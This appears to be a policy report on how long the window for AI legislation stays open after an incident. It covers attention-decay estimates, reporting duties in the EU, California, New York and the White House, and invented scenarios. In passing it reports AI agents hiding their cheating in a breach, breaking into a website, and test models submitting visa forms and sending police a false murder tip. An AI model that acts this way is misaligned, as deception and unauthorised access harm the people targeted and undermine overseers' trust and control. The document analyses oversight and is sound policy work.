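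After the *Exxon Valdez*, more oil spills reached new coasts while a bill was pending, whereas the data breaches that followed Equifax's led to no comprehensive law. This suggests that another incident does more to lengthen the window when it affects new people or when legislators are already working on a bill. People are more likely to see minor failures of the same chatbot as the "glitches" they already dismiss.

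A planner can check whether people are getting used to incidents by comparing the peak in attention after each one. If the peaks keep shrinking, people probably are, but if they hold steady or rise, each incident is renewing the policy window.

### The adjustment checklist

In the table, a small effect means days or a couple of weeks, and a medium effect means several weeks to a few months. A large effect means many months, or the difference between having a window and having none. Evidence is strong if it rests on a rule of procedure or at least five cases, moderate if it rests on three or four cases, or on five or more with clear exceptions, and weak otherwise. The same incident often involves deaths, pictures and victims who speak publicly, so adding a separate extension for each would overstate the window's length.

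| Factor | Shorter | Neutral | Longer | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt harm | Only specialists notice | Harm stays within one town or firm | Many people lose a service or fear for their safety | Medium | Moderate |
| Victims | They settle and stay silent | They are not public figures in the story | They sue or testify, especially about children | Medium | Moderate |
| Blame | AI's role stays in dispute for months | Blame falls mainly on a user or a foreign state | A company admits that its AI did it | Medium | Moderate |
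| Pictures | Nothing to show | Ordinary footage | Striking footage that keeps coming | Small | Weak |
| Known fix | Companies can apply it without a law | No agreed fix | Only a law can impose it | Medium | Moderate |
| Time left in a Congress | Under six months | Six to 12 months | More than a year | Large | Strong |
| Recess | Starts within weeks of disclosure | Is months away | Has just ended | Medium | Weak |
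| Must-pass bill | Has just passed | Has no link to the measure | Is due soon and can carry the measure | Large | Strong |
| Competing crisis | A war or scandal starts soon afterwards | The usual mix of news | Unusually little other news | Medium | Weak |
| Very large disaster | For preventive rules, if emergency work takes over | For measures unrelated to the disaster | For emergency powers and money | Large | Moderate |
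| Head of government | Opposes a law | Has taken no position | Actively wants a law | Large | Strong for opposition, weak for support |
| Parties | Leaders split over the measure | Leaders have taken no position | Leaders of both parties support it | Large | Moderate |
| Industry | United and spending against the measure | Divided | Main companies accept the measure | Medium | Weak |
| Second shock | Each repeat draws less attention | A minor repeat with no bill pending | A similar or worse incident while a bill is pending | Large | Moderate |
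| Staged findings | They make the incident look minor | They add technical detail | They reveal a cover-up or more victims | Small | Weak |
| Later lawsuits | Legislators wait for the ruling | The case is narrow and gets little coverage | The case brings out internal documents | Small | Weak |
| Whistleblowers | Their claims fall apart | They repeat what people already know | They bring new evidence while leaders are negotiating | Medium | Weak |

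## Institutions that can keep an AI incident on the agenda

An institution can lengthen the policy window after an AI incident if it has to return to the incident after press coverage fades. It might have to publish a report by a fixed date, or be able to investigate without waiting for a legislature, force a company to hand over evidence, or act under existing powers. By December 2026, several bodies dealing with AI had some of these features, but none had all four. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers but receives incident reports in private, while the White House's task force has announced public deadlines that it has no clear way to enforce.

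### How an accident investigator works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has three of the four features. Its handling of the East Palestine derailment shows how they work together and how little they can achieve if congressional leaders won't schedule a vote.

Federal law requires the board to investigate civil plane crashes and serious railway accidents, so its investigators set out for Ohio the day after the derailment without waiting for a political decision. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses. It also lets the companies, unions and regulators involved contribute technical experts, but not lawyers.

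On day 20 the board published a preliminary report that pointed to an overheated wheel bearing. On day 139 it opened a two-day hearing in the town and released its evidence. On day 508 its members returned to East Palestine to vote on the cause. They also found that the vinyl chloride in the tank cars had not needed to be burned off. That burn had produced the black cloud that most people remember. Each of these dates gave reporters a reason to return and something new to write about.

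The NTSB cannot make rules. It issues recommendations, and the transport secretary must answer those addressed to the department in writing within 90 days, so a regulator that rejects one has to do so publicly.

The simple attention formula shows why the date of a report matters. Suppose attention peaks at 16 times the threshold and halves every 14 days, so the window would close on day 56. A report on day 42, when attention is down to twice the threshold, draws an eighth as much attention as the original peak. That doubles the remaining attention and keeps the window open until day 70. If the same report came out on day 140, the window would already have been closed for 12 weeks. The report would reopen it for about two weeks, but a bill's sponsors may have turned to other work.

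The rail-safety bill still died, although the NTSB's final vote came with 192 days left in that Congress. The board does better when an agency can act without Congress. An airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. The board issued urgent recommendations 41 days later, and within days the Federal Aviation Administration closed the helicopter route involved.

### AI bodies and duties in December 2026

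| Body or duty | Legal basis | Trigger | Deadline | What becomes public | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, most powerful models | AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, then updates every four weeks | No duty to publish reports | Fixes, restrictions or withdrawal; fines |
| EU national authorities, high-risk systems | AI Act | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, in practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty to publish reports | Fixes, withdrawal or recall |
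| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2027 | Nothing, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's new AI office | RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Yearly report | Little, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision | Agreement with a company | None | Evaluations it chooses to publish | Nothing |
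| White House SI Force | Presidential announcement and a charter | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Statements it chooses to issue | No clear power |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision | Its own choice | None | Reports it chooses to publish | Nothing |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Registration with the House | An incident its members find worrying | None | Whatever its members announce | Nothing |
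| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | The calendar | Yearly report | The report | Nothing |
| OECD monitor and AI Incident Database | An OECD programme and a non-profit project | Mostly news coverage | None | Nearly everything | Nothing |

### Europe: strong powers, private reports

The AI Act defines a serious incident involving the most powerful general-purpose models as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

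The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

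Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent panel of scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert, so an inquiry can start without a report from the company.

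Four-weekly updates go to officials, who have no duty to publish them, so they would affect public attention only if somebody leaked them or the Commission opened a case. They could then keep the incident in public view. In the earlier example of repeated shocks, equal shocks 28 days apart kept the window open for as long as they continued.

Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, have a separate duty to report incidents to national authorities. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for these systems, which in practice postponed the reporting too. If an AI system in a hospital or an electricity network caused an accident in 2027, European authorities might therefore hear of it only through reports required by older product-safety or cybersecurity laws.

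### California and New York

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, limiting it to four kinds of event. The first two are theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, which count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

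It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. The agents hid their cheating, but OpenAI could have argued that this did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. A company must make that judgement about itself, but it risks a fine of up to $1 million if the attorney general disagrees.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of them, with the information anonymised and combined. A summary that included three loss-of-control cases would probably make headlines, but it would be less useful to a campaign about one particular incident, because readers could not tell which company was responsible.

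New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bills in Congress that would override state AI laws could cancel both duties.

### Washington's task force and its deadlines

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American AI safety institute, has no statute of its own and tests models by agreement with their developers. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues called it underfunded and understaffed in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 paper from Stanford University. The center's predecessor had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic had raised $4 billion from Amazon alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act,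 had a section on the center, but Congress has not passed it.

In August, the White House showed a handful of companies the outline of its voluntary review of new models under President Trump's June order, according to IAPP. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the White House to publish the rest in a letter of 9 September. A confidential review might well catch a dangerous model, but it can't bring an incident back into the news.

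The most active federal body is the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which Trump announced on social media on 4 October, five days after the companies signed their voluntary accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

The SI Force took its first action on 9 October, when Anthropic told it that test models had misused government websites. It responded that all AI companies must disclose incidents at once and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, pointed out that it did not say what would happen to companies that did not comply. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, nevertheless called it a rare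 effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

Gailmard and colleagues list what a reporting system has to specify: which events count, what the report must contain, who must report, by when, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. The October statement clearly settled only who must report and by when. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is building a fuller system.

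The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It did not discuss new laws or rules.

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the six companies that had signed the accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board is to review whether it has complied, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

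*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the six named companies only "will aim" to hire an auditor by that date. They have no deadline for finishing an audit, and the listed commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings. The companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Still, reporters can easily check on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. A missed deadline would itself be a small news story, whereas most of the other bodies give reporters less to cover.

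Congress has itself set one firm date. Its December 2025 defense law created a steering committee on the future of AI under the Secretary of Defense and requires the committee to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The committee studies both AI's risks and how the military should adopt AI, so it may not discuss an incident at a private company.

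### The House caucus

Representatives George Whitesides (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) and Don Beyer (D) launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November with 26 founding members. Seven are Republicans, which Smalley found notable given the White House's opposition to regulation (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). The caucus plans to call in developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers when incidents occur.

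For weeks after the Hugging Face breach, requests for hearings did not lead to any. A caucus could hold a briefing within days because it doesn't need a committee chair's approval. But it cannot subpoena anyone or send a bill to the floor, and it has to register again when the new Congress meets in January.

An advisory group can agree on proposals that Congress then doesn't pass. The House's earlier AI task force, with 12 members from each party, published a 273-page report in December 2024, and all 24 members endorsed 14 specific proposals. Some of the proposals passed committees but got no further in that Congress, Beyer said in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025).

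### Britain, the UN and the databases

Britain's AI Security Institute can choose when to publish, and its technical reports have drawn attention to incidents that companies might have described in milder terms. But it has no statutory basis, depends on companies for early access to their models, and is not required to report on any particular incident.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and must summarize the evidence every year for a meeting of governments, which takes place in New York in 2027. The General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy. Its report could establish that a kind of failure is becoming more common, but it might come most of a year too late for a single incident.

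Of these institutions, incident databases publish the most but have the least information about what companies keep private. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that it relies on media reports, so it misses minor events and over-represents famous ones. For 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, the average delay between event and report was 170 days, by which time hardly any of the original attention would remain.

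A database can create news by adding incidents together. Four days after a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian ran a story on the post, which its headline called a study. The database's staff didn't need legal powers to get this coverage. But such claims are only as reliable as the counts behind them. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that the OECD's monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. As Abraham and colleagues explain, a rise like that could come from more harm, more use of AI or more press interest.

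### One incident, week by week

The incident that prompted the SI Force's first action did little damage, so most of the later attention had to come from institutions. This makes it a useful test of whether they can keep an incident on the agenda. An Anthropic test model submitted one visa application through the State Department's public website in May 2026 and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day.

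| Week | Date | Event | Would it bring this incident back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 October 2026 | The SI Force demands reports from all AI companies | It made the incident national news |
| 1 | 15 October | The SI Force holds its first official meeting | Yes, as the task force's first case |
| 6 | 19 November | The House caucus launches | Only loosely, since it cited other break-ins |
| 8 | 3 December | The SI Force sets deadlines for the accord | Only as background |
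| 12 | 31 December | Companies are due to have hired auditors | Only as background, unless Anthropic misses the date |
| 13 | 1 January 2027 | California's first yearly summary is due | Unlikely, since nobody was hurt and the summary is anonymous |
| 17 | 31 January | Board reviews and the defense committee's report are due | Possibly, if Anthropic publishes its review |
| 19 | 12 February | The SI Force's 120 days end | Probably the best chance |

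When the SI Force met on 15 October, the next fixed date on this list was 11 weeks away. The caucus and the December deadlines filled part of the gap, but nobody could have planned around them. The NTSB published a preliminary report less than three weeks after the East Palestine derailment. In Europe, the visa forms probably didn't meet the definition of a serious incident, and any report would have been private.

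No public body had scheduled a return to the incident, but it was back in the news in week 9, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) covered changes to Anthropic's testing.

The dates between 31 December and 12 February are likely to keep AI oversight in the news more than they keep this incident there. Supporters of a general AI law can use any of these dates, but the dates do little to help someone who wants a specific rule against AI agents filling in government forms. A planner estimating a window should add time only for reports that the public will see and that are likely to name the incident.

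The response to the visa forms also suggests that a standing body makes officials react to less damage. The SI Force issued a demand to the whole industry on the day Anthropic contacted it, whereas no comparable federal demand came in the weeks after the much more serious breach in July. But the October incident also followed a month of alarming AI news, so officials might have reacted quickly even without a task force.

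### Are the existing bodies enough?

Those who would rely on existing bodies rather than a new agency can point to the powers governments already have. Gailmard and colleagues note that American drug, consumer protection and road safety regulators can already act against unsafe or deceptive products that use AI, including through recalls. The Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline in June, and the European Commission can order a model off the EU market. After the July breach, OpenAI and outside researchers voluntarily disclosed much of the useful information. On this view, a new agency would spend its first years hiring staff, while existing bodies only need time to learn.

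Gailmard and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same powers. They argue that regulators often lack information about where AI causes harm, and recommend mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest. Events in 2026 support their argument. OpenAI could stay silent for weeks about its agents' break-in at a German website, Sam Altman could decline to testify to the Senate, and the Commerce Department's order ended without a public finding on whether the model had been dangerous.

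More reports would help only if there were people to read them. Cebrian and colleagues expect reports on AI risks to exceed what supervisors can handle. In their simulations, dealing with the highest-priority reports first could lead supervisors to neglect problems that ordinary users had noticed. An overloaded office would also be slow to publish its own reports, and late reports do little to lengthen a policy window.

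Keeping these institutions independent is harder. A president can dissolve the SI Force as easily as he created it, and both the American and British institutes changed their names and priorities in 2025 without a vote in the legislature. The NTSB has more protection because its five members serve fixed terms and no more than three can come from one party, but President Trump dismissed one of them in 2025. A legal duty to publish by a set date is more robust than an independent board, because an administration that wants to keep an incident quiet has to break the law openly or get it changed.

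Nobody has the job of investigating an AI incident that crosses borders. Aviation has no world investigator either, but an international convention settles which country leads an inquiry and lets the countries that built, registered or operated the plane take part. German officials would have had no similar right to join an American inquiry into the agents that took over the German website. On 24 September, as Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, members of the House's bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) urged Trump to seek closer coordination with China on AI testing and incident reporting. Without such an agreement, investigators may be unable to get evidence from a foreign developer while the policy window is open, and a dispute over what happened could last for most of that time.

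## Estimating the window and matching measures to it

Estimating a policy window requires estimating how long attention will keep politicians under pressure and how likely a particular measure is to pass in the time available. In the three invented incidents below, attention lasts about three, eight and 13 weeks. If the president opposes a federal audit law, its chance of being enacted within a year is 13%, 18% and 25%, respectively. An emergency order can easily be issued within any of these windows, while an ordinary US agency rule takes about two and a half years.

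### The procedure

1. Choose one measure and note who has to approve it. "AI regulation" has no window that anyone can estimate.
2. Take the base rate for that kind of measure. For a US statute within a year, 31% is a reasonable start. It assumes one disaster without a law for every disaster with one. Use 15% and 47% as the low and high figures.
3. Calculate the attention window from the two-part curve, with more than one threshold.
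4. Adjust the base rate for the incident and the political calendar.
5. Add scheduled events that could renew attention, such as a hearing or an investigator's report.
6. State a range, and name the assumption that changes it most.

Step 4 is easier with odds, which are the chance that the measure passes divided by the chance that it doesn't. The 31% comes from 8 laws in 26 cases, so the odds are 8 to 18, or 0.44. We assume that a factor with a medium effect multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, and one with a large effect by 3, but nobody has measured these weights. Factors that usually occur together should count as one factor.

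### Three invented incidents

Suppose that each incident becomes public on 1 February 2027, and that the measure is always a federal law requiring the developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent audits and report incidents.

In the first scenario, a company discloses that its AI agents escaped from a test and copied files from another software firm. Nobody outside the two firms loses anything. In the second, criminals use a commercial AI model to attack a company that supplies software to hospitals, and 60 hospitals turn patients away for a week. In the third, an AI system that controls a regional gas network raises the pressure in old pipes, and explosions kill 400 people. The developer admits within three days that the system was at fault.

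We assume that the fast part of attention halves every 2 days, that the slow part halves every 23 days (the median for hurricane hashtags), and that the slow part makes up a quarter of the peak. The peaks are guesses.

| Step | Contained breach | Hospital attack | Gas explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, in multiples of the threshold | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Slow part at the peak | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Halvings until the slow part reaches the threshold | 1 | 2 | 4 |
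| Days of decline (halvings × 23) | 23 | 46 | 92 |
| Days of continuing harm before the decline | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Attention window | 23 days | 53 days | 92 days |
| Scheduled event | Senate hearing, day 20 | Federal report, day 30 | Accident report, day 30 |
| Attention window with that event | 36 days | 66 days | 108 days |

The last row assumes that each scheduled event draws a quarter as much attention as the original peak, with the same split between fast and slow parts. Timing matters a lot for the breach. A Senate hearing on day 60 would come five weeks after attention fell below the threshold and would lift it back above for only about five days. The accident report is the most dependable of the three events because the National Transportation Safety Board also investigates pipeline accidents.

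Changing the slow half-life and the threshold moves the answers a long way. This table leaves out the scheduled events:

| Incident | Threshold | Half-life 11.5 days | Half-life 23 days | Half-life 46 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained breach | Twice as high | 6 days | 8 days | 9 days |
| Contained breach | As assumed | 13 days | 23 days | 46 days |
| Contained breach | Half as high | 23 days | 46 days | 92 days |
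| Hospital attack | Twice as high | 20 days | 30 days | 53 days |
| Hospital attack | As assumed | 30 days | 53 days | 99 days |
| Hospital attack | Half as high | 42 days | 76 days | 145 days |
| Gas explosions | Twice as high | 35 days | 69 days | 138 days |
| Gas explosions | As assumed | 46 days | 92 days | 184 days |
| Gas explosions | Half as high | 58 days | 115 days | 230 days |

The breach could hold politicians' attention for a week or three months, depending mostly on the threshold, because the slow part of the decline in attention starts only just above it. For the gas explosions, planners learn more by measuring the half-life, which they can do within a few weeks of the event.

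In the breach, only specialists notice the harm, which divides the odds by 1.5, but a company admits responsibility, which multiplies them by 1.5, so the two cancel out. The hospital attack affects many people, which multiplies the odds by 1.5, and most of the blame falls on criminals, which doesn't change them. The gas explosions get both increases. An early date in a Congress doesn't raise the odds, because most of the congressional cases behind the base rate also happened early in a term. If the president opposes the law, the odds are divided by 3. The figures in brackets come from the low and high base rates.

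| Incident | Chance of the audit law within a year, president opposed | Same chance, president neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Contained breach | 13% (6–23%) | 31% (15–47%) |
| Hospital attack | 18% (8–31%) | 40% (21–57%) |
| Gas explosions | 25% (12–40%) | 50% (29–67%) |

The assumed weights make the president's position matter more than the difference between a breach that hurt nobody and one that closed 60 hospitals. If opposition divided the odds by 2 instead of 3, the three chances would be 18%, 25% and 33%.

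The date can matter as much. If the hospital attack became public on 17 July 2028, with 170 days left in the Congress, the odds would fall by another factor of 3, making the chance with a hostile president 7%. The attention window would still last 53 days, but the August recess and the election campaign would take up most of it.

In the February version, the first obvious vehicle for the law is the defense bill due in December 2027, about ten months after the incident. Committees usually start writing that bill in late spring or summer. With their scheduled events, the three attention windows close on 9 March, 8 April and 20 May. Supporters therefore need to get a firm promise from a committee chair while attention lasts, and then hold the chair to it after the pressure has gone.

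For the hospital attack, a planner could report that pressure will probably last about eight weeks, but could last from three weeks to five months. The audit law has roughly an 18% chance of passing by February 2028, or 40% if the president drops his opposition.

### How long each kind of measure takes

"Yes" in this table means that there is enough time, not that the measure will pass.

| Measure | Times on record | One month | Six months | Two years |
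|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 3 days (order against Anthropic) | Yes, if the power exists | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary agreement | 75 days (September accord) | If drafted beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Executive order | 5 days (after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown); 334 days (Biden's AI order) | If drafted beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| US agency rule with public comment | About 2.5 years on average | No | No | If drafted beforehand |
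| State law | 199 days (New York); 356 days (California) | No | If drafted beforehand | Yes |
| Federal statute | 298 days (median after disasters that led to laws) | Only in a national emergency | If drafted beforehand | Yes |
| EU amendment | 187 days (nudification ban); about 20 months on average | No | If drafted beforehand or added to a pending bill | Yes |
| Treaty | 153 days (Chernobyl conventions); 8 years (reactor safety) | No | Narrow duties, if drafted beforehand | Narrow duties; strict ones only if drafted beforehand |

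A measure can be quick to adopt because it does little. The White House announced the September accord 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Stan reports that the accord's four commitments had no dates for the first 65 days. The executive order that President Trump signed with the accord replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

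The figure for agency rules comes from a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, summarised in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The study covers economically significant rules and counts time from when an agency first lists the rule on its public agenda. The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years on average. Rules that began with an extra early round of consultation took more than four years, though agencies may use that round mainly for rules that would be difficult anyway.

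Agencies spend much of that time collecting and answering comments from the public, companies and specialists. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes how Congress can press a slow agency with letters, hearings, extra money or threats to its budget. All of these depend on members still caring about the rule, which is doubtful two years after an incident.

If an agency has "good cause", such as an emergency, it can issue a binding interim final rule without waiting for comments. It normally asks for them afterwards. The Small Business Administration released its first rule for pandemic loans within a week of the 2020 relief law, although Congress had told it to skip prior comment. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report from Congress's auditor, counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them, about one in nine, without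 first publishing a proposal.

Outside the pandemic years, there were only two to ten such rules a year. An agency would have a much stronger case for good cause after an attack that closed hospitals than after a breach with no public victims. A major rule also normally has to wait 60 days before it takes effect, and other rules 30, unless the agency can justify a shorter wait. An agency still needs a law that gives it authority over the subject, so good cause alone would not let it create a licensing system for AI models.

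States can act quickly when a bill is already moving. Governor Newsom signed two more California AI laws by 9 September 2026, within 55 days of Hugging Face's disclosure, as IAPP reported. Both bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dated from early 2025. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so a new bill responding to a July incident may have to wait until January.

EU averages for passing a law count from the Commission's proposal, so they leave out the time between an incident and the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) puts the average at 17 months for laws that Parliament and the national governments agreed at first reading between 2019 and 2024. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* shows that urgent files, which took 1.7 months on average, lower that figure. Without them, the average was 20 months,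 which is the better estimate for a contested change to the AI Act.

Parliament used its urgent procedure for 61 files in that term, nearly all because of Brexit, COVID-19 or the war in Ukraine. One of them, a law to speed up ammunition production, took 78 days from proposal to signature. Most of the files were narrow and had broad support, and they were often temporary. Parliament has since tightened the procedure, so the Commission must now justify each request in detail.

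An even faster route is Article 122 of the EU treaties, which lets national governments act without Parliament. Measures under it have to be targeted, temporary and economic. They could fund emergency repairs after an attack on hospitals, but could not permanently regulate AI models.

How long a treaty takes depends mostly on its subject. Governments adopted two conventions on warning and assistance within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, but they didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until June 1994, more than eight years after it. A treaty requiring countries to report AI incidents might be adopted within a window of two years or less, but one limiting how they train models probably would not.

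### A regulator's timetable

By day 3, a regulator should know which model was involved, who was running it and whether it is still running. The regulator should have told the developer to keep its records, by legal order if possible and otherwise by public request. Its lawyers should have settled which existing powers clearly apply, because the June order against Anthropic raised doubts about whether export law covers a chatbot. The regulator should announce the date of its first public report, so that nobody can delay it quietly.

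A regulator should issue any emergency order by the end of week 2, with an expiry date and a clear condition for lifting it, and publish its first report within a few days. In the breach example, attention falls below the threshold on day 23, so a thorough report in week 6 would help less in passing a new law than a short one on day 18. US agencies cannot simply campaign for a bill, but congressional staff can ask them for technical help with the text. The regulator should have that text ready, along with a list of bills that could include it.

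By month 2, only the gas explosions would still be drawing attention above the threshold without a scheduled event. Any part of the plan that companies or party leaders strongly oppose needs a sponsor who can bring it to a vote by then. If it has none, the regulator should focus on the parts that can wait for a must-pass bill. An interim final rule should be out by this point, because an agency that waits much longer will find it hard to argue that it had no time for public comment. Any voluntary agreement should include deadlines and a duty to publish the results.

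By month 6, the regulator needs a permanent replacement for the emergency order. If the replacement is an ordinary rule, the regulator should already have published the proposal, since the remaining steps may take a year or more. It should also have started hiring. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on preparing governments for advanced AI, argues that finding scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years. A second public report is most useful shortly before the legislature settles its next must-pass bill.

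### The second clock

A law has to arrive while the models it covers are still in use. The number of model generations that pass before it applies is roughly

generations = (enactment lag + delay before the law applies) ÷ time between models

If developers replace their leading models every six months, a law that passes ten months after an incident, close to the median for past disasters, and takes effect 18 months later would arrive after four replacements. Without the 18-month delay, it would arrive before the second. Halving the delay would save nine months, much more than passing the law two months faster.

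Long delays are common. SB 813 gives California until 1 January 2028 to name the organisations that will assess new models for risks, according to IAPP. AB 1405 gives the state until 1 January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors, almost 28 months after Newsom signed it.

A law can be out of date even sooner if it defines its subject badly. Winter and Bullock point to SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments and the bill would still have covered the most expensive American models. But the bill would have missed some models about as capable as the ones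 it covered.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, since agencies can update definitions faster than legislatures can. That is true of small technical changes, but an update that counts as an economically significant rule could take the usual two and a half years, longer than many statutes take. A quick procedure exists for uncontroversial changes, but the agency has to withdraw the rule if it receives adverse comments, and a company that the new definition would cover has a strong incentive to object. A legislature that wants fast updates would have to authorise a faster procedure in the law. It would also have to give officials more power with less scrutiny, a drawback that Winter and Bullock acknowledge.

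Another way to keep a measure from becoming obsolete quickly is to tie a duty to an event instead of a date or a list of models. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only once a specified condition occurs, such as a model reaching a certain level of hacking ability. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a voluntary trigger of this kind in President Trump's June order. The order's request for early access applies to each new model, so faster releases do not make it obsolete.

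Companies and agencies need some time to prepare, so starting the simplest powers at once and the rest later makes more sense than removing the delay altogether. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI draft does this for emergency orders to halt a model, which the Commerce Secretary could issue almost immediately. But they call the 18-month wait for most of the bill's other measures its biggest problem.

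### How the estimate goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to assume that heavy attention in the first month means a law will follow. Press reports, hearings and bipartisan statements are more likely when a law is coming, but they are also common when none is. In September 2026, Everett and Gold reported that the pre-election window was essentially shut, only six days after Gold had reported a possible Senate bill.

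A planner can use odds to calculate how far such news should move an estimate. Suppose that reports of an imminent bill appear in 80% of cases where a law later passes and in 50% of cases where none does. Such a report multiplies the odds by 80/50, or 1.6, which raises the 13% chance for the contained breach to 19%. A planner who jumps to 60% because several senators sound confident is assuming that this kind of news almost never comes before a failure.

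A quiet recess is only weak evidence that the window has closed, because legislatures go quiet in a recess whether or not a bill will eventually pass. If 80% of successful bills and 90% of failed ones go through a quiet recess, the silence lowers a bill's chance of passing only from 13% to 12%. The lack of any sponsor after members return is much stronger evidence.

A planner who gave up in September 2026 would have had no say in what that autumn's bills contained. About two months after the Senate talks stalled, there were three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues note that, unlike the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, none of the three would override stronger state laws. Only one had a Republican sponsor, so their chances of becoming law may not have improved much.

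It is safer to decide in advance when to revise an estimate, for example on day 30, on day 90 and when a new legislature meets. On each date, the planner should measure the half-life again and check whether anybody who controls a vote has made a public commitment.

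## Whether to prepare before an incident, and how

Preparing before an AI incident is probably worthwhile for anyone who wants to influence the laws that follow, mainly because having a finished draft law saves weeks while politicians are still paying attention. The case for preparing is weaker than its supporters often suggest, since most of the evidence comes from crises in which somebody used a plan, and unused plans are harder to find. The case is strongest for work that would be useful even without an incident, such as hiring experts and testing draft laws on their critics.

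### The argument for preparing

The argument for preparing before an incident has three premises: policy windows are short, drafting and coalition-building are slow, and officials in a crisis use whatever proposals are already available. If all three hold, people who start work after an incident will mostly be too late.

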